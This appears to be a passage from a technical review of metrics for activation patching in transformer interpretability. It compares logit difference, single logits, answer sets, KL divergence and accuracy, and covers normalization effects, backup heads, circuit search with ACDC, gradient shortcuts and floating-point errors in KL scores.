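The first term is the patch's own contribution. The second is a side effect of the new scale, which also rescales everything already in the stream. Apart from the constant bias, it equals the old logit difference times the relative change in scale. On a typical IOI prompt, where the difference is 3.56, a patch that raises $\sigma$ by 2% has a side effect of about −0.07. That hardly matters for a head that moves the difference by 2, but it would cancel most of the effect of a head that raises it by 0.1.

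Nanda uses geometry to explain which patches normalization is likely to distort. Scaling $x$ changes nothing after normalization, because its length changes in the same proportion. A small change at right angles to $x$ barely alters its length, so it passes through almost linearly. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly always close to right angles, so a patch to the output of a single head should also pass through almost linearly. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patch that replaces the whole residual stream. Nanda tested a gradient-based shortcut that estimates patching effects by assuming linearity, and expected it to work almost perfectly on residual stream patches near the last layer. It failed there, and Nanda blames normalization.

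*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small. The exact measure removes the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the normalization, while the usual approximation keeps the old scale. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the exact effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The discrepancy was zero in a copy of the model fine-tuned with a constant in place of each normalization's division. That copy's loss on held-out text was 3.08, against 3.01 for an ordinary fine-tuned copy.

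An error of half the effect is large, but it applies to a single logit, and the formula suggests that the logit difference has a smaller error. The error is proportional to the quantity being rescaled, so for a logit of 15, the same 2% change in scale would produce an error of about 0.29 instead of 0.07. Normalization divides both names' logits by the same number, so most of the error is common to both and cancels in the subtraction.

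The approximation also seems better at showing what a component does than how large its effect is. Hanna and colleagues compared it with patched direct effects for the most important neurons in one late MLP layer of their greater-than circuit. The two methods gave nearly identical patterns across the possible years and differed only in magnitude.

Normalization doesn't make an individual patching score wrong, because the patched run recomputes the normalization. But the scores of several patches need not sum to the total effect.

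Normalization can also hide part of a component's importance. Ablating a head usually reduces the residual stream's standard deviation, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that ablation reduced this scale on 91% of the tokens examined when the head's output came from another prompt, and on all of them when it was set to zero. This growth made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because the effect varies a lot from token to token and the calculation limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

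### Reactions in later layers

Additivity also requires that later layers not react to a patch, but they often do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers one at a time and found that another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, which might teach it to keep backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the compensation as about 0.7 of the lost effect, so only about 0.3 of the effect remains visible.

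Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a normally inactive backup head would supply 1.4 if the first head failed. Noising the first head lowers the difference by only 0.6, and noising the backup alone has no effect. Noising both lowers it by 2, so the separate effects add up to less than a third of the joint effect, even though contributions to the residual stream add linearly. Using the logit difference doesn't avoid this problem, because the heads interact inside the model, before the metric is applied. A joint effect can also exceed the sum of the separate effects. Zhang and Nanda, for example, patched adjacent MLP layers together and found a larger peak than the sum of the single-layer effects.

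Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that compensation is a special response to damage. They model the effect of a downstream unit $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, meaning how strongly the experimenter ablates the upstream signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ is a fixed property of the unit that is there with or without ablation, and its sign determines whether the unit opposes or reinforces the missing signal. On a factual task in four models from the Gemma, Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested followed this law.

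If the law holds widely, a patch that removes twice as much of a signal would cause twice the reaction, so the total effects of patches on that signal would still add up, scaled up or down by the reacting units. The evidence so far comes from one task, and 13 of the 81 directions didn't fit.

### When damage looks like recovery

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that wipes out all the information in the model leaves every token with the same logit, so the difference is 0. That is halfway from −3 to +3, so the patch gets a normalized effect of 0.5 even though it restored nothing. Nanda makes the same point about IOI, where replacing the logits with zeros "recovers" half of the difference.

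Heimersheim and Nanda consider the main risk of logit difference to be that a patch can raise it just by breaking the model. Corrupted runs often give the wrong answer a high probability, so almost any patch that breaks the model will lower that answer's logit and raise the logit difference. They consider log probability and probability safe from this problem, but Nanda's earlier post warns that all three metrics can rise when a patch only suppresses the wrong answer.

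Which of them is right depends on the kind of damage. In the invented example below, the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" 0.03, a logit difference of 3. The corrupted run swaps these two probabilities. One patch gives all 50,257 tokens the same logit. The other replaces the two names' logits with their average and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Run | Logit difference | Normalized effect: logit difference | Normalized effect: probability | Normalized effect: log probability |
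|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, no patch | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All tokens equal | 0 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −2.44 |
| Only the two names equal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Clean | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the damage is total, probability and log probability both fall, because "Mary" loses the advantage that names had over other words. When the patch erases only the information about which name is right, all three metrics recover substantially, log probability the most. Log probability can rise even when the damage is total if the corrupted model is extremely confident. Nanda imagines a run in which "Rome" has a logit of 100 and every other token has 0, where bringing "Rome" down to 0 raises the log probability of "Paris" from −100 to about −11.

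As a remedy, Heimersheim and Nanda propose looking at the two answers separately. In the row where all tokens are equally likely, the log probability of "Mary" falls from −3.5 to −10.8 and that of "John" from −0.5 to −10.8, which would not happen in a real recovery. If the logit of "John" falls while that of "Mary" stays the same, the patch has only suppressed the wrong answer.

This check doesn't catch a patch that only makes the logits of the two names equal. Such a patch raises the logit of "Mary" by 1.5 and lowers that of "John" by 1.5, exactly as a patch that restored half of the right information would. A different corrupted prompt helps more. After "Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a bag to", the model has little reason to prefer either "Mary" or "John", so the logit difference starts near zero and erasing information doesn't increase it. The size of the effect can also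 help rule out erasure. Erasure alone can't push the difference past zero, so when the clean and corrupted values are equal and opposite, an effect well above 0.5 must involve information about the answer. Single heads seldom have effects that large.

Layer normalization produces a weak version of the same false positive. If a patch adds irrelevant material that raises the normalization scale by 10%, a logit difference of −3 shrinks to −2.73, and the patch gets a normalized effect of about 0.05.

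Nanda describes a factual recall example in which damage and recovery are hard to tell apart. The clean prompt asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the corrupted prompt asks the same about the Colosseum, and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". GPT-2's tokenizer splits the landmarks into "E", "iff", "el", " Tower" and " Co", "los", "se", "um". Patching the residual stream in the early and middle layers had a large effect at both the third and fourth tokens. Nanda suspects that the model has already recognised the Colosseum at "se" but recognises the Eiffel Tower only at " Tower". If so, patching the fourth token brings in the Eiffel Tower and patching the third only removes the Colosseum, but both raise the logit difference.

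### The choice of foil

One way round this problem is to change the foil. Nanda suggests that "Paris" minus "Berlin" might be the most principled score here, because Berlin is the wrong answer to both prompts. Suppose a patch lowers the logit of "Rome" by 3 and raises that of "Paris" by 0.2. Its effect is 3.2 with "Rome" as the foil and 0.2 with "Berlin". In general, the effects under two foils $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by

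$$\big(\Delta z(r) - \Delta z(f_1)\big) - \big(\Delta z(r) - \Delta z(f_2)\big) = \Delta z(f_2) - \Delta z(f_1)$$

The answer's own logit cancels, so any disagreement between foils comes entirely from what the patch does to the wrong answers.

With "Berlin" as the foil, the score doesn't depend on whether the model still prefers "Rome", so a patch could put "Paris" far ahead of "Berlin" while "Rome" stays on top. A researcher needs "Rome" as the foil to find what moves the model from one answer to the other, but "Berlin" is better for finding where the model retrieves facts about the Eiffel Tower. Reporting both takes almost no extra compute, because the patched run already produces every logit.

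The same gap appears whenever a third token becomes the top prediction. Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" 0.60, "John" 0.03 and "the" 0.10, and a noising patch adds 4 to the logit of "the". Now "the" has a probability of 0.86 and "Mary" has 0.09, but the logit difference between the names is still 3, so the patch scores zero. KL divergence would register the change because it covers the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, some other token quite often has a higher logit than both names on IOI prompts.

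If the foil comes from a different category than the answer, the logit difference no longer cancels effects shared by the answer's whole category. With "of" as the foil instead of "John", a head that raises all names would get full credit, because it raises "Mary" and leaves "of" unchanged. The score would then mostly measure whether the model expects a name. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual foil as a completion of matched syntactic form, which avoids this mistake but still leaves many cities or names to choose from.

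Gaussian noising makes the choice of foil harder. Zhang and Nanda used the foil from the matching replacement prompt, which makes the two corruption methods easier to compare. But adding noise to the Eiffel Tower's embeddings doesn't particularly push the model toward "Rome", so "Rome" is an arbitrary wrong city, and a patch that happens to affect its logit will still change the score. On the other hand, a noised run is less likely to be confident in the foil, so a patch that damages the model has less room to raise the score by lowering the foil's logit.

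### Sets of answers

When there is no one natural foil, Nanda suggests comparing the answer with a "basket" of similar tokens, such as the other three letters in a multiple-choice question, a thousand common first names, or the capitals of Europe. Other tasks, such as greater-than, have many correct answers. In both cases, the researcher has to turn a set of logits into one number.

Summing the logits fails when the set of correct answers $A$ and the set of wrong answers $B$ differ in size, as they did in Zhang and Nanda's greater-than score. Adding a constant $k$ to every logit changes the difference of sums by $(|A| - |B|)\,k$, where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of tokens in the two sets. Means avoid this, and so does the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

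$$\ln \sum_{t \in A} e^{z_t} - \ln \sum_{t \in B} e^{z_t} = \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Take three correct tokens with logits 5, 0 and 0, and two wrong tokens with logits 3 and 3.

| Constant added to every logit | Difference of sums | Difference of means | Difference of log-sum-exps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.33 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.33 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.33 | 1.32 |

The difference of sums changes sign under a shift that doesn't affect the model's output. The other two scores stay the same, but they have opposite signs. The log-sum-exp is higher for the correct set because the model gives that set 3.7 times as much probability as the wrong one. The mean is higher for the wrong set because two of the three correct tokens have low logits, which count as much as the likely token's logit.

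The mean has the clear advantage of corresponding to a fixed direction in the residual stream, the average of $u_t$ over one set minus the average over the other, so the additivity argument applies unchanged. The log-sum-exp weights each token by its share of the set's probability, so its weights change with the logits. In the example, raising the leading correct token's logit by 1 raises the log-sum-exp by 0.99, while raising one of the others by 1 raises it by 0.01. The mean rises by 0.33 in both cases.

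The log-sum-exp is better for determining which set the model will choose from. The mean is better for splitting a score into contributions from single components, provided that the tokens in each set are about equally plausible. If a set contains a thousand names, most of which the model would never produce in that context, the mean measures how far the answer's logit is above a typical name's, while the log-sum-exp measures how far it is above those of the few plausible alternatives.

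### The answer's logit on its own

Some researchers drop the foil and use only the answer's logit. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, which studies how Llama-70B, a much larger model than those in Zhang and Nanda's experiments, picks items from a list. One prompt asks for the fruit in a list, and a second asks for the vehicle in a different list that also contains a fruit. They ran the model on the second prompt but gave one attention head the query vector it had computed on the first, which determines what the head attends to. If the head carries the instruction to look for a fruit, the logit of the fruit in the second list should rise.

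One paper ranks attention heads by how much patching raises a single token's logit. It uses logits instead of probabilities on the grounds that a logit has a more direct linear relationship with the influence of a patch. The paper calls this score a logit difference, but the usual logit difference compares two tokens within each run and then takes the change between runs.

A single logit has no absolute scale, but Nanda finds it an acceptable metric when the two inputs are similar. Heimersheim and Nanda say that it often tracks log probability without saturating. They recommend subtracting the mean over the vocabulary from all the logits, which the TransformerLens library does by default.

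Centring the logits removes only what all tokens share. If a head adds 1 to the logits of a thousand names in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the mean rises by 0.02, so "Mary" keeps 0.98 of the boost. This is why Zhang and Nanda say that the logit of the indirect object alone may not control for a head that raises all names. Heimersheim and Nanda's summary of the metrics lists the single logit as independent of the total probability of a name, but their warning about components that contribute to many logits suggests that it is not.

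The single logit is a better metric than the logit difference when the main worry is that a patch damages the model. If a patch destroys the information that made the model say "Rome", the logit of "Paris" needn't change, so there is no false recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda rate the single logit "maybe" for the risk of favoring a broken model, and the logit difference "yes". However, the single logit is more sensitive to layer normalization, for the reason given above.

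To find heads that work together, Sen Sharma and colleagues went back to comparing the target item with its rivals. They trained an on/off switch for every head to raise the target's logit while lowering those of the other items in the list, so the objective wouldn't favour a set of heads that raised every item's logit equally.

### Effects that leave the output unchanged

A patch can raise the logit difference without changing the model's answer. In the three-token example, patch B raised it by 2 and left the model's top choice unchanged. When the answer is already far ahead of the foil, the logit difference can keep growing with no visible effect on the model's text. For example, a rise from 6 to 10 makes the answer 22,000 times as probable as the foil instead of 400 times.

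Heimersheim and Nanda reply that a search for components needs this sensitivity. Many components usually contribute to a behaviour and no single one determines it, so a metric that moves only when the output changes would miss most of them. Nanda expects a single patch will rarely recover more than half of the difference in log probability between two runs, and thinks a result of that size is significant even though it can look like almost nothing when measured as probability.

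The filter heads show why a logit metric is useful and why it may not be enough. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching one head was often too weak to influence the final output, partly because other heads worked against the change, but the rise in the target's logit still let them rank the heads. They then tested the selected heads together more strictly, measuring the share of prompts on which patching the whole set made the target the most probable item in the list. They report this share, which they call causality, next to the average rise in the target's logit. They selected the heads using prompts about kinds of objects, and the other rows test them on new kinds of question.

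| Kind of question | Average rise in the target's logit | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Category of object | 9.03 | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 7.33 | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 7.02 | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 5.04 | 0.504 |
| Word that rhymes | 0.65 | 0.041 |

The rise in the target's logit and the patch's success rate rank the five kinds of question in the same order, so the logit rise is a good guide to which patches matter, but it doesn't reliably show how often they change the answer. The rises for profession and landmark differ by only 0.31, yet the patch succeeds on 84% of prompts for one and 58% for the other. Success also depends on how far the target trailed before the patch and how the patch changed the other items' logits, and the rise in the target's logit measures neither.

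## KL divergence: scoring the whole output distribution

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it captures changes that the logit difference misses. In the earlier example, a noising patch added 4 to the logit of "the" and left the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged, but the divergence from the clean run is 1.45. Lowering the logit of "Mary" by 1 on a typical IOI prompt, where "Mary" has a probability of 49%, gives a divergence of only 0.12.

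KL divergence also doesn't need a foil or a list of correct answers. Conmy and colleagues point out that it therefore applies to any task in which a model predicts the next token.

Its drawback is that it also counts changes unrelated to the task. On a typical IOI prompt, about half of the probability is on words other than the two names. Suppose a patch adds 1 to the logits of some of these words and subtracts 1 from the logits of the others, with a quarter of the total probability in each group. The divergence is 0.24, twice that of the patch that lowers "Mary", although the logit difference between the names does not change. This is less of a problem when the corrupted prompt is made by swapping names, because a patch then carries over few unrelated differences.

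### Direction and reference run

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The first distribution supplies the weights, so swapping the two runs changes the result. Conmy and colleagues put the full model first and the patched model second. Zhang and colleagues likewise put the clean run first in their KL score.

The order of the two distributions matters most when a patch makes a likely word very unlikely or a very unlikely word likely. In the invented cases below, one word's probability changes from 0.5 to one in a million or the other way around, and the other words keep their relative proportions.

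| Change from clean to patched run | Clean run first | Patched run first |
|---|---|---|
| The word falls from 0.5 to one in a million | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| The word rises from one in a million to 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

With the clean run first, KL divergence is large when the patch removes something the model would normally predict. This suits the usual question of whether a circuit still produces what the full model produces. With the patched run first, it is large when the patch makes the model predict something it otherwise almost never would, which helps identify patches that break the model.

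A researcher also has to choose a reference distribution to compare the patched run with. If the reference puts all its probability on the correct answer, KL divergence reduces to $-\ln P_{pt}(r)$, the negative log probability from the earlier section. If the reference is the clean run, KL divergence measures how closely the patched run matches the model's original output, including its mistakes. If GPT-2 small gets an IOI prompt wrong, a patch that makes it answer correctly increases the divergence.

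### Small changes: half the variance

Suppose a patch changes the logit of each token $t$ by $\delta_t$. Let $\mathrm{E}_{cl}$ stand for an average over tokens weighted by their clean-run probabilities. Softmax turns the new logits into

$$P_{pt}(t) = \frac{P_{cl}(t)\,e^{\delta_t}}{\mathrm{E}_{cl}[e^{\delta}]}$$

and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact formula:

$$D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{pt}) = \ln \mathrm{E}_{cl}[e^{\delta}] - \mathrm{E}_{cl}[\delta]$$

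For small changes, $e^{\delta} \approx 1 + \delta + \delta^2/2$ and $\ln(1+x) \approx x - x^2/2$. The average of $\delta$ cancels, which leaves

$$D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{pt}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{E}_{cl}[\delta^2] - \mathrm{E}_{cl}[\delta]^2\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{cl}(\delta)$$

When the logit changes are well below 1, the KL divergence is about half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a divergence of zero, because the changes have no variance. Swapping the two runs gives the same leading term, so their order hardly matters for small effects. The approximation is poor for large logit changes. For the patch that added 4 to the logit of "the", it gives 0.72, while the true divergence is 1.45.

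For small logit changes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the changes under the original output distribution. If only the answer's logit changes, by an amount $a$, that variance is $P(1-P)a^2$, where $P$ is the answer's original probability. At a probability of 49%, lowering the logit by 1 gives a divergence of 0.12, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.00125, about a hundred times less. When many components each contribute a little, their individual scores therefore sum to much less than the score for patching them together. If ten heads each add 0.1 to the answer's logit, noising them one at a time gives scores that sum to 0.0125, but noising all ten together gives 0.12.

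This also makes a KL heat map look sparser than a logit-difference heat map of the same patches. A head with three times the effect on the logits has about nine times the KL divergence. The square root of twice the divergence undoes the squaring, because for small changes it equals the standard deviation of the logit changes.

KL divergence also differs from the logit difference because it weights tokens by their probability. On a typical IOI prompt, "John" has a probability of about 1.4%, so a small change to its logit has about 18 times less effect on the divergence than an equal change to the logit of "Mary". The logit difference counts both changes equally.

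KL divergence doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered a logit. Noising a Name Mover head lowers the logit of "Mary", and noising a Negative Name Mover raises it. A fall of 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.119, and a rise of 1 gives 0.121. KL divergence detects both heads but can't show which one helps the task, so a researcher who noises the clean run needs a second metric, such as the logit difference, to tell them apart.

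### How denoising restores the sign

The denoising effect can be expanded in the same way. If $\delta_t$ is now the change in token $t$'s logit relative to the corrupted run, the effect is

$$D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{cor}) - D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{pt}) \approx \sum_t \big(P_{cl}(t) - P_{cor}(t)\big)\,\delta_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{cor}(\delta)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_{cor}$ weights tokens by their probabilities in the corrupted run. The first term is linear and has a sign. It is positive when the patch raises tokens that the clean run favours and lowers tokens that the corrupted run favours. When noising, the starting run is also the reference run, so the two probabilities are equal and this term disappears.

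If a clean run gives "Mary" 0.60 and "John" 0.03, and a corrupted run swaps these two probabilities and leaves the others unchanged, the first term is 0.57 times the change in the logit difference between the names. A patch that adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "John" has an exact effect of +0.53, while the opposite patch has an effect of −0.61.

For small patches and symmetric prompts like these, the KL score in denoising is therefore close to a rescaled logit difference. In noising, it instead measures how much the output changes in any direction, so KL scores from the two methods mean different things.

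The second term is never positive. A patch that only moves probability among words whose probabilities are the same in both runs scores slightly below zero, so a small negative score isn't enough to identify a negative component. Unlike the probability effect, this effect has no lower limit. Its upper limit is the distance between the clean and corrupted runs, 1.71 in this example, and dividing the effect by that distance gives a score where 1 means full recovery. A patch that overshoots the clean run scores less than one that matches it.

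### Negative components and automated circuit search

Conmy and colleagues chose KL divergence for their automatic search algorithm, ACDC, partly because a circuit can beat the full model on logit difference. Noising a Negative Name Mover raises the logit difference, so an algorithm that tried to keep the logit difference as high as possible would always remove that head. The resulting circuit would do the IOI task better than GPT-2 small but describe the model less accurately. When they optimized for logit difference on IOI, their runs recovered none of the negative heads.

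KL divergence rises whether a circuit does worse or better than the full model. ACDC removes a connection only if the divergence rises by less than its threshold, which favors keeping negative heads.

Conmy and colleagues also considered requiring the subgraph's logit difference to match the model's instead of maximizing it, but found this unstable. In one run of an early version that maximized the logit difference, the subgraph's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the published IOI circuit has 3.55. When the subgraph is above the model's value, the matching rule discards helpful components that it would keep if the subgraph were below, so the result depends on the order of the tests. KL divergence does not have this problem. If the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's came entirely from the answer's logit, a circuit at 5.0 would have a divergence of about 0.24 from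 the model and a circuit at 1.5 about 0.45.

A third rule removes a connection if doing so changes the logit difference by less than the threshold in either direction. In principle this keeps negative heads, but on IOI it did much worse than KL divergence, and worse even than maximizing the logit difference.

The table compares the metrics more broadly, by how well each search recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. Each score is the area under a curve that plots the share of the circuit's connections found against the share of other connections wrongly included. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The task metric is the logit difference for IOI and Docstring (completing a Python function's documentation) and the probability difference for greater-than. Subnetwork probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and HISP ranks components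 by a gradient.

| Task | ACDC: KL | ACDC: task metric | Subnetwork probing: KL | Subnetwork probing: task metric | HISP: KL | HISP: task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

For ACDC, KL divergence is far better on IOI and greater-than. The paper's text describes Docstring as the exception, but KL divergence scores slightly better there too. For the other two methods, the task metric is slightly better in five of six comparisons, all except subnetwork probing on IOI. KL divergence mainly helps a search that removes connections one by one, where a signed metric can drift above the model's value.

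The comparison wasn't set up to favour KL divergence, because the researchers who found the reference circuits had used the task metrics. These hand-built circuits are also imperfect, and probably include some connections that don't matter and miss others that do. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the "least flawed" metric they tried, but say the results vary too much between tasks for general conclusions.

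KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a search keeps negative components either. In the IOI runs, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds. The variance formula suggests a reason. If earlier removals changed the logits by $\delta$ and the next removal changes them by $\epsilon$, the divergence rises by about

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{cl}(\delta, \epsilon) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{cl}(\epsilon)$$

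The covariance can be negative. For example, if earlier removals have lowered the logit of "Mary" by 1, the divergence is 0.12. Removing a negative head that raises this logit by 1 then brings the divergence back to zero, so ACDC removes the head. If ACDC had tested the head first, removing it would have increased the divergence by 0.12. At a very small threshold, ACDC removes few helpful connections, so removing a negative head has less damage to offset. This is probably only part of the explanation, because ACDC starts from the output and tests late heads such as the Negative Name Movers early.

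### A gradient of zero

Testing connections one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and the number grows quickly with model size. Attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut that Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. For a connection with clean activation $a_{cl}$ and corrupted activation $a_{cor}$, the estimated effect of noising on a metric $M$ is

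$$(a_{cor} - a_{cl}) \cdot \nabla M$$

where $\nabla M$ is the gradient of the metric, taken in the clean run. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score every connection.

Gradient-based estimates of patching effects fail for KL divergence when the gradient is taken at the clean run. The divergence from the clean run is zero there and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum. Its gradient is therefore zero, and every connection gets an estimated effect of zero. The same follows from the variance formula, which depends on the square of the logit changes and so is flat where they are zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) identified this problem and used the task metrics instead.

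It also makes the HISP scores in the table hard to interpret, because HISP ranks components by a gradient taken in the clean run, and that gradient should be zero for KL divergence.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid the problem by averaging gradients over several inputs that lie between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. If $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings, they run the model on the blends

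$$z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z'), \qquad k = 1, \dots, m$$

and use the average gradient in place of the gradient at the clean run. This applies a technique called integrated gradients, which other researchers had developed for scoring input words. The last blend is the clean prompt itself, where the gradient of the KL divergence is still zero, but the others contribute.

As a simplified example, suppose the divergence grows as $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ while the input moves from clean ($x = 0$) to corrupted ($x = 1$), so the true effect is 0.5. The gradient at $x$ is $x$, so the estimate is 0 at the clean run and 1 at the corrupted run. Averaging the gradients at the five blends for $m = 5$, which lie at $x = 0.8$, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, gives a closer estimate of 0.4.

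Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$ steps, which takes five times as long as a single gradient, and found that results barely changed beyond two. They tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they built circuits from the highest-scoring connections and measured how much of the model's performance each circuit kept. On IOI, circuits from gradients of the logit difference levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, with or without averaging, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8. Circuits from the averaged KL gradients didn't have this shortfall. On every task, the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of performance came from either real patching or the averaged KL gradients.

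Zhang and colleagues argue that KL divergence suits this use because researchers typically judge circuits by their KL divergence from the full model, so the search directly optimizes the evaluation metric. Hanna and colleagues judged their circuits by logit difference and probability difference, so their results show that searching with KL scores can also find circuits that do well on other metrics.

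However, a circuit can score high on a task metric while missing components that work against the task. On a task where the model names the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds, the averaged KL gradients found a circuit of 2,000 connections that fully matched the model's performance. Neither set of circuits from real patching came close. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the KL circuit may have done so well because it left out important heads that work against the task. To guard against this, they rank connections by the absolute size of their scores, since ranking by signed score would give circuits that perform better but leave out the heads that hurt performance.

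Averaging doesn't make the estimates of single effects accurate. For the task metrics, the averaged gradients had about the same estimation error as the single gradient, although they correlated better with real patching scores and agreed with them more often on the top 50 or so connections. They are therefore useful for choosing a circuit's connections, but a real patch is much better for measuring the size of one effect.

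### Rounding errors in small scores

KL divergence shrinks quadratically as effects get small, so many scores are small enough for rounding errors to matter. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in PyTorch, the software library most interpretability researchers use.

The usual formula sums $P_{cl}(t) \ln \frac{P_{cl}(t)}{P_{pt}(t)}$ over all tokens. The terms are positive for tokens that lost probability and negative for tokens that gained it, and they almost cancel when the distributions are similar. If the logit of a token with probability 0.5 changes by 0.001, the individual terms are a few ten-thousandths, but their sum is about $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. The relative rounding error of 32-bit numbers is up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the error can be half as large as the result. With 16-bit numbers it is about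 $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is far larger than the result, and the computed divergence can even be negative.

Circuit scores are often in this range. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the median connection scored $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$. If its whole effect fell on the answer, the answer's logit would change by only about 0.003.

Yang and colleagues used an existing circuit-discovery library to noise connections one at a time, then compared the library's scores with a 64-bit calculation on the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. For GPT-2 medium, they tested a 13% sample of the connections. The last two columns show how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections each method identified correctly.

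| Task and model | Precision | Wrong scores | Top 1,000 correct | Top 1,000 correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 45.8% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 32-bit | 58.8% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 16-bit | 81.4% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 16-bit | 6.8% | 69.8% | 99.9% |
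| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 16-bit | 81.1% | 37.5% | 99.9% |

At 32-bit precision the errors are common but mostly harmless, because they affect scores below about $10^{-6}$. Researchers can still correctly identify the most important connections. A threshold of $10^{-6}$ misclassifies between 23 and 84 connections in these three settings, and a threshold of $10^{-4}$ misclassifies none. The larger model has more wrong scores because its scores are smaller, with a median of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but this comparison covers only one pair of models and one task.

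At 16-bit precision, the errors affect the top of the ranking. The share of wrong scores is also a poor predictor of accuracy there. In GPT-2 small, Greater-than has far fewer wrong scores than IOI, but its top 1,000 are much less accurate.

PyTorch users who complain about negative values are usually told to set them to zero. This leaves the positive errors unchanged, and in the three 32-bit settings about three quarters of the wrong scores are positive.

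The repair is to compute the divergence directly from the two runs' logits, without first rounding them into probabilities. If $w_t$ is the log of the ratio $P_{cl}(t)/P_{pt}(t)$, calculated from differences between logits, then

$$D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{pt}) = \sum_t P_{pt}(t)\,\big(w_t e^{w_t} - e^{w_t} + 1\big)$$

This equals the usual formula because the added terms, $-e^{w_t} + 1$, sum to zero when weighted by $P_{pt}(t)$. Every term in the new sum is zero or positive, so nothing cancels between tokens. For small changes each bracket is close to $w_t^2/2$, so the sum is the half-variance form plus the exact corrections. Yang and colleagues evaluate the brackets with a series when $w_t$ is near zero, because computing them directly would bring the cancellation back. On a GPU with 32-bit logits, the calculation takes about 3 to 10 times as long as PyTorch's function.

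Running the model at 32-bit precision matters more than repairing the divergence formula. With 16-bit numbers, most of a GPT-2 connection's score is noise from running the model, which no formula for the divergence can remove. The median IOI score in GPT-2 small was $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ at 16 bits, more than 200 times the 32-bit value. Even with the divergence computed accurately, the 16-bit ranking of connections had a correlation of only 0.63 with the 32-bit ranking for GPT-2 small and 0.39 for GPT-2 medium. The repair also didn't measurably improve the half-precision circuits that ACDC found for IOI in GPT-2 small, because each removal affects all later ones.

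Wu and colleagues had a different problem with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, where the KL divergence was infinite. In theory, softmax gives every token a positive probability, but a computer rounds very small probabilities to zero. If the patched run gives a token zero probability and the clean run doesn't, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to zero when the token's logit is about 104 below the highest one. Wu and colleagues also saw zeros in 64-bit arithmetic, which requires a gap of about 745. They left KL divergence out of their main results, although they say their experiments with it led to the same conclusions. Computing log probabilities directly from the logits should avoid this problem, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a negative number that the computer can store.

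## Accuracy, rank and other all-or-nothing scores

Accuracy records whether the correct answer is the model's top prediction, so it changes only when the top prediction does. Logit difference and KL divergence also register smaller changes. Top-k accuracy is less strict and only requires the correct answer to have one of the k highest logits.

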